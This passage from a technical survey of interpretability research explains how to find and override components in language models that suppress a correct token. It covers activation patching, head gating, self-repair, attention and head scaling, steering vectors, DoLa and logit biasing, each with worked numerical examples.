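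Averages have the same problem to a lesser degree. Ahmad and colleagues found that the mean is close to neutral across a balanced set of pairs but not for each pair. If the neuron's value is 5.1 on another true statement and 4.9 on its partner, the same mean of 4.5 is a dose of −5 on the true statement. The neuron moves by only 0.6, however, so a large dose isn't always a large disturbance. An average can also be a value that never occurs. If a head always writes strongly towards one of two tokens, its average write may favour neither.

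A resampled value is realistic, but the result depends on the prompt it comes from. In the table, replacing a component's value on the true statement with its value from another true statement removes none of its effect. If an MLP block lowers the score of the correct city on every prompt about a capital, replacing its output with that from another such prompt may preserve part of the suppression, such as a general push towards common words. Using several source prompts and reporting the spread would show how much the choice of prompt matters.

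### Copying an output from a successful run

Activation patching avoids an arbitrary baseline by copying a component's output from a related prompt on which the model succeeds. The usual score is

restoration = (patched margin − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin)

The clean margin comes from the successful prompt and the corrupted margin from the failed one. The patched margin comes from running the failed prompt with one output copied from the successful run. A score of 0 means copying the output had no effect, and 1 means it restored the whole difference.

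In the earlier example, an opening sentence about Turku lowered Helsinki's margin from +4 to −0.5, so the denominator is 4.5. The investigator copies the output of one head at a time, at the final "is", into the run that includes that sentence:

| Output copied | Patched margin | Restoration |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0 |
| Head P | +1.3 | 0.4 |
| Head Q | −1.4 | −0.2 |

Head P restores 40% of the difference, which is more than enough to put Helsinki ahead. Any score above 0.11 would do that here.

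Head Q's negative score means that its output from the successful run is worse for Helsinki than its output from the failed run. Like L10H7, Q might lower the score of whatever token the earlier layers favour, and those layers favour Helsinki more strongly when the prompt doesn't mention Turku. Q could therefore be a suppressor, but it didn't cause the failure.

Head P's score may be positive because its output in the successful run supports Helsinki or because its output in the failed run supports Turku. To distinguish these explanations, the investigator can replace P's output in the failed run with its average over unrelated prompts. If that also raises the margin, P was probably working against Helsinki, though the problems with averages described above still apply.

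The score is unreliable when the clean and corrupted margins are close. If they are +0.2 and +0.1, a change of 0.3 gives a score of 3. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of the same form to score whole sets of components, and notes that a few very large values can outweigh low ones in an average.

### Causal head gating

Testing heads one at a time can miss effects that depend on several heads. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a gate for every attention head at once, keeping the model's weights fixed. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output, so 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 removes it.

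The fit adjusts the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible over a whole dataset. This should open the gates of useful heads and close those of harmful ones. But a head that makes no difference could end up with any gate value, and a value near 1 would make it look useful. Nam and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(correct text) − λ Σ_h log(*g*_h / (1 − *g*_h))

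Here *g*_h is the gate of head *h*. The second term pushes every gate towards 1 when λ is positive and towards 0 when λ is negative. Nam and colleagues keep this push small, so that it mainly affects heads that matter little to the task. They first fit the gates with λ at zero, then run two more fits from that starting point. The fit with positive λ gives a set of gates called *G*⁺, and the fit with negative λ gives a set called *G*⁻.

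| Class | Gate in *G*⁺ | Gate in *G*⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | *G*⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − *G*⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | *G*⁺ × (1 − *G*⁻) |

A head is facilitating if its gate stays open when the fit pushes it to close, and interfering if its gate closes when the fit pushes it to stay open. For instance, a head whose gate is 0.1 when pushed open and 0.05 when pushed closed scores 0.9 for interference, 0.05 for facilitation and about 0.1 for irrelevance.

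Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks in syntax, common sense and mathematics. They repeated every fit with ten random seeds. The table shows the percentage of heads that scored at least 0.5, as a range across the four models.

| Task | Interfering in all ten fits | Interfering in at least one | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one |
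|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.0–0.2 | 51.3–59.2 | 0.7–1.5 | 67.9–72.8 |
| Common sense | 0.0–0.6 | 22.2–55.7 | 3.0–18.7 | 56.6–75.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.1–1.3 | 13.8–47.2 | 18.3–38.3 | 74.4–81.1 |

At most 1.3% of heads interfered in every fit, which is about nine of the 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B. But up to 59.2% of heads interfered in at least one fit.

Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Suppose head B raises the margin by 3, and head A responds only to B's output and cancels 2 of the 3. If a fit keeps B's gate open, A interferes. If the fit closes B's gate because a third head provides the same support, A has nothing to cancel and is irrelevant. A list of interfering heads would therefore apply only to one arrangement of the gates.

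The figures alone don't establish how much of the variation has this cause. If each head had an 8% chance of landing in the interfering class in any one fit, only because the optimisation is unstable, about 57% of heads would land there at least once in ten fits. Requiring a head to interfere in all ten is also strict, because a head with a 60% chance in each fit would do so less than 1% of the time. The share of fits in which each head interferes would be more informative than whether it interferes at least once or in all ten.

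There is better evidence that the classes are meaningful within a given fit. As Nam and colleagues closed the gates of interfering heads, starting with the highest-scoring, the correct text became more probable until no interfering heads were left. Closing facilitating heads made it less probable. But they kept the other heads at their *G*⁺ values, so a head that interferes in that setting might not interfere in the unmodified model. An investigator would still have to remove the head from the unmodified model and measure the margin.

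Head gating was also designed for task performance, so using it to find suppressors would require a dataset of failed prompts with the target token as the correct text. The score would then reflect the target's probability instead of its margin over a chosen rival. The search would also leave out the MLP blocks, which the method does not gate.

The fit requires gradients with respect to the gates but not the weights. There is one gate per head, or 1,024 in the 8-billion-parameter model, and fitting takes minutes. Since NNsight supports backward passes, researchers could run the method through NDIF. It would not work on a service that only lets them read and edit activations.

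### Learned rankings, and tests without gradients

*Matryoshka Attribution* also learns a mask by gradient descent, but it produces a ranking of components. At each training step, it picks a random number of components to keep and partly or wholly replaces the rest with their values from another prompt. It then adjusts every component's score so that the highest-ranked ones preserve the model's original answer. Because the number varies, one training run covers sets of every size. Arora and colleagues estimate that training separate masks for different sizes would take about 50 times as much computation.

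The method averaged 5.6 on the official test of a public benchmark for this task, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark averages the restoration formula over sets of different sizes, with the complete model at 1. An average far above 1 means that some partial models had a larger margin than the complete one, so some of the replaced components must have been lowering the margin relative to their replacements. The bottom of such a ranking would be a reasonable place to start looking for suppressors, although that was not Arora and colleagues' aim.

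Without gradients, every test requires another run of the model. The table gives the number of runs per prompt for attention heads alone.

| Test | GPT-2 Small (144 heads) | Llama-3.1-8B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| One normal run, then each head removed alone | 145 | 1,025 |
| Every pair of heads removed together | 10,296 | 523,776 |
| Every possible combination | 2^144 | 2^1024 |

Arora and colleagues point out that a complete account would require removing every combination of components, because their effects don't simply add up. No one can do that, even for GPT-2 Small.

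Removing whole attention blocks first takes fewer runs than testing every head. In the Llama model, removing each block in turn takes 32 runs, and testing every head in the three most promising blocks takes another 96. But a block with one head that lowers the margin by 3 and another that raises it by 3 will look as if it does nothing.

An investigator could also estimate the gradients for head gating by changing each gate slightly and rerunning the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, this would take about 1,024 extra runs per prompt for each step of the fit.

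### Self-repair

Later components can change their output to offset a removal, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer's output, another layer compensated. This surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, a technique that favors backups by randomly disabling parts of a network during training.

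Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect falls from 2 to 0 but the logit falls by only 0.5, later components have made up 1.5. Rushing and Nanda ran the model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, replaced heads' outputs with resampled ones, and examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers, other components made up part of the loss, but the compensation varied. Results were similar in models of other sizes and families.

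The most detailed numbers come from testing GPT-2 Small on the sentences about John and Mary. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. Earlier research had identified eight backup heads that take over when the name mover heads are removed.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of the right name over the wrong one | 2.57 | 2.29 |
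| Direct contribution of the eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |

Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The margin alone may therefore understate the name movers' contribution, which it puts at an apparent 0.28.

Some of the repair comes from heads that oppose the right name less after the removal. McDougall and colleagues divided the repair among the later heads by how much each head's contribution to the margin rose. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of it, because copy suppression weakens when there is less copying to suppress. Other heads had no large negative effect in the intact model but began to support the right name after the removal.

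Normalisation can also contribute, because it scales up what remains when a removal shortens the final state. When Gong, Lu and colleagues held the normalisation scales fixed in their test, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in influence, so rescaling explains only a small part of that increase. Ahmad and colleagues estimated that rescaling accounts for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked in their own models.

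### Backups that wake up, or brakes that release

Gong, Lu and colleagues treat backups as largely dormant until something fails. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of removing a candidate head twice, first in the intact model and then with the name movers already removed. The score is the increase in the size of the effect from the first measurement to the second. The method needs two shared runs plus two for each candidate, or 284 runs per prompt for the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 Small. It doesn't need gradients.

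The score ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method depends on removing the right heads first. The score was much weaker outside this circuit. In twelve further tests, its rank correlation with a direct measurement of repair averaged 0.123, although it was positive in eleven.

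Ahmad and colleagues argue that repair needs no waking up. In their true-or-false task, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carry more than half of the model's verdict. They changed the core's dose gradually and measured how much each of 81 later components (neurons and other fixed directions) supported the right verdict. For 68 of them, the support followed a line with a reliable slope:

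support = *own* + *γ* × dose

Here *own* is the component's support when the core gives no signal, and *γ* is its response to the core. In 52 cases *γ* was negative, so the component supported the right verdict more as the core supported it less. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from opposing the right verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal. The lines also predicted the components' support at intermediate doses that the researchers had left out of the fit. If a component switched on only when the core failed, its support should stay flat and then rise.

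If they are right, many of the components that repair a model are suppressors when it is intact. But a negative slope isn't enough to establish that, as these two invented counterweights show:

| Dose of the core | Support from X (*own* = 1, *γ* = −3) | Support from Y (*own* = 3, *γ* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −2 | +2 |
| 0 | +1 | +3 |
| −1 | +4 | +4 |

Both support the right answer more when the core is disturbed, but only X opposes it in the intact model. An investigator looking for suppressors should therefore check the value at +1, not the slope.

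The two accounts are also compatible. On the sentences about John and Mary, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes, and three did not. McDougall and colleagues had likewise found both heads whose opposition weakens and heads that start to contribute. The counterweights in the true-or-false task came from a list of components whose output vectors favour or oppose words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 doesn't describe the models as a whole.

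### Hidden and apparent suppressors

Self-repair can hide a suppressor just as it hides the name movers. Suppose an MLP block lowers the target's margin by 3, and a later head suppresses whichever token is ahead. In the intact run, the target is behind, and the head lowers its margin by only 0.5. With the MLP block removed, the target is ahead when it reaches the head, which now lowers its margin by 3, so the removal raises the final margin by only 0.5.

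| Test | Margin |
|---|---|
| Intact model | −1 |
| MLP block removed | −0.5 |
| Head removed | −0.5 |
| Both removed | +2.5 |
| MLP block removed, head frozen at its output from the intact run | +2 |

Removing either component alone raises the margin by 0.5 and leaves the rival ahead, so neither looks important. Removing both, which is called joint ablation, raises it by 3.5. That is 2.5 more than the sum of the separate effects, which shows that the two components interact but not which of them adjusts to the other.

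Freezing the head prevents it from responding to the MLP block's removal. The investigator saves the head's output from the intact run and inserts it into the run without the block. The margin then rises by 3, which is the block's effect apart from the head's response. Gong, Lu and colleagues used the same technique to confirm that backup heads produce the repair. After they removed the name movers, freezing the eight documented backups reduced the margin by a further 0.57, compared with 0.90 for the eight heads that their method ranked highest and 0.27, with a wide spread, for eight random heads.

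Self-repair can also make a component that supports the target look like a suppressor. Suppose a head adds 1 to the target's margin but also triggers a later neuron that subtracts 1.5. Removing the head raises the margin by 0.5, so the head is a suppressor under the definition of suppression, which counts every effect of a removal. With the neuron frozen at its output from the intact model, removing the head lowers the margin by 1, the head's own contribution. Removing the neuron instead of the head would raise the margin by 1.5 and keep the head's support.

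To find such pairs, an investigator can adapt conditional co-ablation by removing a suspected suppressor and measuring how each other component's effect on the target's margin changes, including the sign of the change. The original score measures only the size of a change in the whole output distribution, so it would not distinguish a component that has begun to lower the target's margin from one that has begun to raise it. Joint ablation, freezing and this adaptation need only live access, because they work by saving and replacing activations. Researchers have demonstrated joint ablation and freezing on open models, but the adaptation is only derived from the original method.

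If the investigator freezes every later component and the normalisation scale, the run measures only the removed component's direct contribution to the margin, which a detailed log already provides. Frozen runs also don't show how the model behaves in use, when nothing is frozen. In the example with the MLP block, freezing the head shows that the block lowers the target by 3, but a user of the model with that block removed would still get the rival token.

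## Overriding suppression without removing its source

An investigator can make a suppressed target token win by adding enough support for it, without changing the component that lowered its score. Models A and B, the two invented networks that both answer "Turku", illustrate how this differs from removing that component. Only Model A contains evidence for Helsinki, and an MLP block outweighs that evidence.

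| Change | Margin in Model A | Margin in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| MLP block's write removed | +3 | −1 |
| 2 added to Helsinki's logit | +1 | +1 |

Removing the suppression restores the correct answer only in the model that knew the capital, whereas adding 2 to Helsinki's logit makes Helsinki about 2.7 times as likely as Turku in both models.

Many interventions partly remove suppression and partly override it. Halving a suppressor's write removes half of its effect. Doubling the write of a component that supports the target outweighs the suppressor but leaves it in place. Multiplying a suppressor's write by −1 removes its suppression and adds an equal amount of support for the target.

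The table lists the main interventions in the order they act, from attention to the final logits. The investigator chooses the number *k*.

| What changes | Formula | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| One attention weight | *A*_ij ← *k* *A*_ij | Live access to attention weights |
| One head's output | *v* ← *k* *v* | Live access to separate heads |
| Many activations, each with its own multiplier | *h* ← (1 + *βα*) *h* | Live access, and gradients to learn each *α* |
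| The residual stream, by an added direction *d* | *h* ← *h* + *k* *d* | Live access, and saved activations or gradients to find *d* |
| The score used to pick a token | log *q*_final − log *q*_early | Next-token probabilities decoded from an early layer, which normally takes the unembedding matrix |
| The output logits | *ℓ* ← *ℓ* + *δ* | Output access with a logit-bias setting, and token probabilities to learn *δ* |

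All the experiments described below used open-weight models, so any claim that a method can be used on a closed model is an inference from the access the method needs.

### Changing attention at one position

Prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned are a convenient test because the investigator knows both the target token and its rival in advance. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 Small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used only facts that the model completes correctly without the opening sentence. With that sentence, the model gave the false answer (here "Google") a higher probability than the true one ("Apple") in 96% of cases.

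The word "Redefine" arguably makes "Google" the correct answer, and Ortu and colleagues treat "Apple" as the mistake. But for an investigator who wants to recover the memorized fact, "Apple" is the target token and "Google" is the competing token.

A few heads in layers 9 and 10 did much of the copying of "Google" to the output. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, attended to the same word and lowered its logit more than any other head. This is the copy suppression that McDougall and colleagues described, but here it helps the target, "Apple", by suppressing "Google". When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of prompts on which "Apple" scored higher than "Google" fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

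They then left the copying heads alone and strengthened the two heads that opposed them, multiplying each one's attention weight from the last position to "Google" by 5. They had tried 2, 5, 10 and 100, and 5 produced the most factual answers. GPT-2 Small now answered "Apple" on 50% of the prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%. The edits changed two of GPT-2 Small's 33,264 attention values and three of Pythia's 270,848.

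This small change has a large effect, but it works by pushing "Google" down, since the two heads give "Apple" less support than the average head in their layers. If the comparison is only between those two words, some third token could still come first. The edit also takes the heads outside their normal range. Ortu and colleagues changed the attention weights after the softmax, so they no longer add up to one, and a weight of 0.4 becomes 2, which no prompt could produce.

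### Scaling one head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used a similar conflict but scaled a head's entire output. Their prompts stated a false capital and then asked for the real one, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They made 62,992 prompts by pairing each of 248 countries and territories with almost all of the other capitals, then checked which city appeared in the model's full sentence.

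To find the heads, they ran Pythia-1.4B on 200 of these prompts and calculated how much each head's write directly favoured one city over the other. They selected a "memory head", which favoured the remembered capital, and an "in-context head", which favoured the city in the prompt. They then multiplied each head's value vectors by a constant, which scales its write by the same constant.

Without any change, the model gave the prompt's city 26% of the time and the remembered capital 43% of the time. Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 changed these to 86.2% (88% in the paper's abstract) and 4%. A multiplier of zero would remove the head's effect, so a negative one goes further and reverses it. If the head had been adding 2 to Warsaw's margin over London, it would now subtract 1.4.

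If the target is "London", for example because the user has supplied an update, the memory head suppresses it, and reversing that head works very well. Recovering "Warsaw" was much harder. Scaling the memory head up worked best, but it raised the share of remembered capitals only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention heads may not be enough for this, because other research has linked stored facts to the MLP blocks.

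The two papers seem to disagree about how well attention edits can restore a remembered fact. Ortu and colleagues suggest that their wider range of topics, different prompts or more focused edit could explain this. Two other differences probably matter too. Ortu and colleagues tested only facts that the model could already complete, whereas the list of capitals included obscure ones, such as that of Akrotiri and Dhekelia. A small model may never have learned these, and amplifying a memory head can't restore a fact the model never learned. Ortu and colleagues also compared the scores of two tokens, which are easier to change than the content of a whole sentence.

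The memory head's weights mostly promote geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same heads and multipliers to CounterFact, a dataset of facts on many subjects, the model gave both the remembered answers and the prompt's answers less often, and gave more answers that were neither. An investigator who finds a multiplier that works for capitals should therefore expect to repeat the search for other kinds of fact.

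### Learning a few multipliers

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, learned a multiplier for every chosen location in the network at once, rather than selecting one head and trying values by hand. A location is a combination of a layer, a token position and a type of output, such as that of an MLP block. Each activation *h* becomes *h*(1 + *βα*), where *α* is the learned number for that location. The right answer should be more likely than the wrong one when *β* is 1, and less likely when *β* is −1. When *β* is 0, the model is unchanged.

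The training minimises a sum of three penalties:

average of [max(0, *m* − margin at *β* = 1) + max(0, *m* + margin at *β* = −1)] + *λ*_F × (change in the output distribution) + *λ*_M Σ |*α*|

The first penalty is zero when each answer wins by at least *m* in its own direction. The second discourages side effects by penalizing the KL divergence between the probabilities of all tokens before and after the edit. It can't reach zero in a successful edit, because swapping two answers also changes these probabilities. The third pushes most multipliers to zero, so that the edit affects few locations.

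Stoehr and colleagues compared this scaling with learning a vector to add at each location. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one location per layer and token, scaling requires learning 912 numbers, and adding vectors requires 1,459,200. On GPT-2 Small, across many training settings, the two methods offered similar trade-offs between flipping the answer and leaving other tokens alone. Scaling usually changed far fewer locations.

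Scaling did worse when both were tested with the same settings. The table shows the average shortfall in logits when a stated capital conflicts with a remembered one. A shortfall of zero means the edit always put the intended answer ahead in both directions. The dynamic version calculates each multiplier from the activation, so it can also handle prompts of different lengths.

| Method | Training prompts | New prompts | New wording |
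|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multipliers | 0.99 | 1.57 | 2.66 |
| Added vectors | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2.16 |
| Dynamic multipliers | 0.11 | 0.30 | 2.10 |

All three lost most of their reliability when the wording changed. These settings may have suited vectors better than multipliers, but the results show that a sparser edit can flip fewer answers. The largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters, and both tasks used artificial prompts.

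Scaling is appealing for finding suppressed knowledge because it can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what a component already writes. But a reversal can produce a right answer even when nothing in the model supports it. In Model B, the head adds −1 to Helsinki's margin, so multiplying its write by −1 moves the margin from −1 to +1. If only multipliers of zero or more were allowed, Model B could reach at best a tie through direct effects. This restriction is an inference from the arithmetic, and Stoehr and colleagues did not impose it.

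As with head gating, learning the multipliers takes gradients but not the weights.

### Adding a direction

A steering vector is a direction that an investigator adds to the residual stream to make some property stronger. The simplest recipe, according to Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, is to subtract one average from another:

*d* = average activation on examples with the property − average activation on examples without it

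The investigator adds a direction *d*, scaled by *k*, to the state at a chosen layer during a run. If the addition comes just before the output and normalisation keeps the same scale *s*, the target's margin over its rival changes by *k* *d* · (*u*_target − *u*_rival) / *s*. Any direction that favours the target even slightly will therefore put it ahead if *k* is large enough. If the addition is made at an earlier layer, the effect is harder to predict because later blocks also respond to it.

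Wu and colleagues compared many ways of finding *d* on two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. An AI judge scored the steered replies for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every steering method, and fine-tuning came second. Bhalla and colleagues had also found that prompting worked better. The comparison is less fair to steering for a suppressed token, because a prompt that asks for "Helsinki" gives the answer away.

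Vectors can also represent a task instead of a concept. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that contain worked examples, such as several countries with their capitals. Adding it while the model processes a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task. A task vector is a state saved from a prompt with examples, and it serves the same purpose by replacing the model's state on the new prompt.

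Researchers introduced both methods with results from a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and on 11 tasks, such as capitals, antonyms and translation. The table shows the percentage of model–task combinations in which the vector recovered a given share of the accuracy the model reached with five examples in the prompt.

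| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they use the best layer for each combination. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and in some models no layer worked. The number of heads needed also varied. In Mistral-7B, the function vector for capitals had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. However, Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested that had at least 13 billion parameters.

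These tests measured whether a vector can make a model perform a task, not whether it can restore one suppressed answer. Even so, they give good reason not to assume that a layer or strength that works in one open model will work in a closed one.

### Activations for detection, gradients for intervention

An investigator who has only activations also has trouble finding a useful direction. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Finland is" and the investigator wants a direction that favours "Helsinki" over "Turku". The model's state at "is" comes before either word, so it is the same vector in both cases and the difference is zero. Adding each word to the prompt and recording the state at that word gives a contrast, but that direction separates text that already contains "Helsinki" from text that already contains "Turku", whereas the edit has to act at "is", before the model has chosen a word.

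A gradient avoids this because it measures how a small change to the state at "is" would change the loss for a given next word. The gradients for "Helsinki" and "Turku" therefore differ even though the state is the same.

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared directions computed from activations, from gradients with respect to activations, and from gradients with respect to the model's weights. For each source, they computed directions both by averaging the differences between paired examples and by training a small network. They tested the directions on 15 tasks, including grammatical number, a country's language and the sentences with two names, in ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters.

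Directions from activations were best for detection, which meant telling examples of a property apart from other text. Intervention meant raising and lowering the probability of the relevant tokens, using only edits that kept a measure of ordinary language modelling within 1% of its normal value, and directions from gradients were best for this.

The strongest interventions changed the weights. But averaged gradients with respect to activations, which require no change to the weights, had about twice the effect of averaged activations. Features from sparse autoencoders had the weakest effect, changing the probability by an average of 0.050, or 0.075 when Drechsel and Herbold selected the features from states before the target token. Since selecting from those states helped only a little, position alone probably doesn't explain the advantage of gradients.

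The advantage of activation gradients largely disappeared when Drechsel and Herbold used all layers together instead of selecting one. They chose each layer for steering by how well the method detected the property there, so some methods may not have been tested at their best layer for steering. The tests measured only a single token, not the text that followed.

The result suggests using recorded activations to detect when a property is present, for example whether a state resembles those from runs where the model failed. A direction that detects the property well may be a poor choice for an edit, and an investigator can't test the edit with recorded runs alone. Identical states are a problem only for pairs with the same preceding text. When the preceding text differs, the investigator can still subtract the average state of failed runs from that of successful ones, but the resulting direction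 will include every other difference between the prompts.

Recorded activations can supply one gradient. The readout difference *r*, which an investigator can estimate from final states and token scores, is the gradient of the margin with respect to the normalised final state. It shows how to change the last state to favour the target, but not how to change an earlier one. With live access and no gradients, the investigator could estimate an earlier gradient from small changes, as with head gating, but this would take 4,096 extra runs per prompt for one position in one layer of a model with 4,096 dimensions. Both routes are derived, and Drechsel and Herbold tested neither.

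### Contrasting layers

An older idea was to compare the network's predictions at different layers and favour tokens whose probability rises in the later ones. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" is a plausible answer at every layer, while the probability of "Olympia", the right answer, rises only in the higher layers. Subtracting the early prediction from the final one should therefore raise "Olympia" relative to "Seattle".

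At each token, the method applies the logit lens to a set of earlier layers and picks the one whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. Each candidate token *x* then gets the score

score(*x*) = log *q*_final(*x*) − log *q*_early(*x*)

where *q* is the probability at that layer. A softmax turns the scores into new probabilities. Tokens with less than a set fraction of the top token's final probability, usually a tenth, are out of the running, because otherwise a very unlikely token could win by rising from almost nothing.

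Chuang and colleagues tested their method on four sizes of LLaMA, an early Meta model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The method raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points.

Da Silva and colleagues later tested DoLa on ten models. They found that the original multiple-choice scoring used the differences above as log-probabilities without applying the softmax, an omission that can favour or penalise longer answers. With this corrected, the gain for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was smaller but still substantial. Most newer models gained nothing. The table shows the average share of probability that some of the models gave to true answers on TruthfulQA.

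| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Their explanation is that, in the models they examined, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers are both near zero in the early layers and then rise at the same layer, so an early prediction can't help to separate them.

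DoLa is also unsuitable for recovering a token that the last layers suppress. For any two tokens that pass the cut-off, the softmax totals cancel, so the new margin is the final margin minus the early one. In the worked example for recorded activations, the target's margin was +1.41 after the head and −0.39 after the MLP block that suppressed it. If the early margin is taken after the head, DoLa's margin is −0.39 − 1.41 = −1.80, so the target falls further behind. The last-layer repairs that Lv and colleagues tried on GPT-2 fit this case better because they weaken the late change, which DoLa amplifies.

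### Biasing the logits

The last place to intervene is after the network has finished, by adding a bias to the target's logit. This is the only intervention here that needs no access to the model's internals, and an investigator can also use it to measure a margin. Adding *b* to the logit multiplies the target's odds against every other token by *e* to the power *b*.

When the investigator already knows the answer, choosing the bias is trivial. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, asked whether a single list of biases, one for each token in the vocabulary, could improve a model on questions it had not seen. The same list applies at every step of every reply. They learned it in four steps:

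1. Let the model answer a set of training questions, and mark each reply right or wrong.
2. Pick random positions in each reply, and record the token there and the probability the model gave it.
3. For each token *y*, add up 1/(probability) over the positions where *y* appears in a right reply, and divide by the total number of positions picked. Call the result *Z*(*y*).
4. Set the bias to log(*c* + *Z*(*y*)), minus the average of this quantity over the vocabulary. The small constant *c* prevents extreme values for tokens that appear rarely.

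Dividing by the probability stops common tokens from getting a high score just for being common. Suppose the researchers pick 1,000 positions, and two tokens each appear at 40 of them with a probability of 0.1. If 16 of the first token's appearances are in correct replies, its *Z* is 16 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.16. If 8 of the second token's appearances are in correct replies, its *Z* is 0.08. Ignoring *c*, the first token's bias is higher by log 2, or 0.69.

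On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the learned biases raised accuracy on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, from 30.30% to 33.14%. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so this gain is probably real. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 22.20% to 28.90%, but that is only three more right answers out of 45. Fine-tuning the model worked better than the learned biases.

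The learned biases favoured mathematical formatting, digits, phrases that open a solution and a marker that ends the reply. They discouraged restating the question and drifting into a tutorial. Cohen and colleagues point out that a fixed list of biases can't supply the right reasoning, because it applies the same correction to every question. The extra correct answers therefore seem to come from replies that stick to the problem and finish properly. The model may already have been able to reach some of them, but the result doesn't suggest that one component had been suppressing the correct token.

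A hand-chosen logit bias does not help locate a suppressor either. The software adds it after every component has written to the residual stream, so its effect on the next token can be predicted from the original logits alone. If an investigator already knows that Helsinki's logit is 1 below Turku's, they can predict that adding 2 will put Helsinki ahead, and they learn nothing new about the network by running the test.

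The bias also applies to prompts where "Helsinki" is the wrong answer. If "Helsinki" trails "Stockholm" by 1.5 after "The capital of Sweden is", the same addition of 2 puts "Helsinki" ahead and causes a new mistake.

Cohen and colleagues learned their list of biases from only the outputs and token probabilities, but they used open models and software that accepts a bias for every token. For the method to work on a commercial service, the interface would have to return the probability of each generated token and accept a long list of biases. Without those probabilities, a customer could still set a bias by hand, if the interface accepts one, but could not use this method to learn it.

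## What a restored token proves

A large enough logit bias makes any model output "Helsinki", so the return of the target token is not in itself evidence that anything had suppressed it. A removal test is more informative because it adds nothing in the target's favour. Even so, suppose an investigator removes an attention head and the model switches from "Turku" to "Helsinki". The head had suppressed a correct prediction only if four premises are true:

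1. The model carried evidence for "Helsinki" on that prompt.
2. The head lowered Helsinki's margin over Turku.
3. Removing the head made "Helsinki" the top token.
4. No other effect of the removal explains the change.

When an intervention restores the correct token, the investigator observes only that the answer changed. Any further claim, such as that the head normally suppresses the token, needs separate evidence. Even the change is weak evidence if the investigator tried many heads before finding one that produced it.

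### Evidence for the target

Removing a component may make a network output "Helsinki" even if it has no information about Finland's capital. Removing the attention head from Model B, the invented network that lacks the fact, left a tie. In such a network, a slight bias toward famous city names would break the tie in favor of "Helsinki".

Removing a head may restore "Helsinki" only because it releases a preference for famous names. Countries whose capital is less famous than another city can help test for this. If the same removal changes the answer for Australia's capital from "Canberra" to "Sydney", this explanation is probably right. A more direct test is to leave the head out, find a component that seems to support "Helsinki", and replace its output with the output it produces on a prompt about Sweden. If the component carries the evidence, the answer should move towards "Stockholm".

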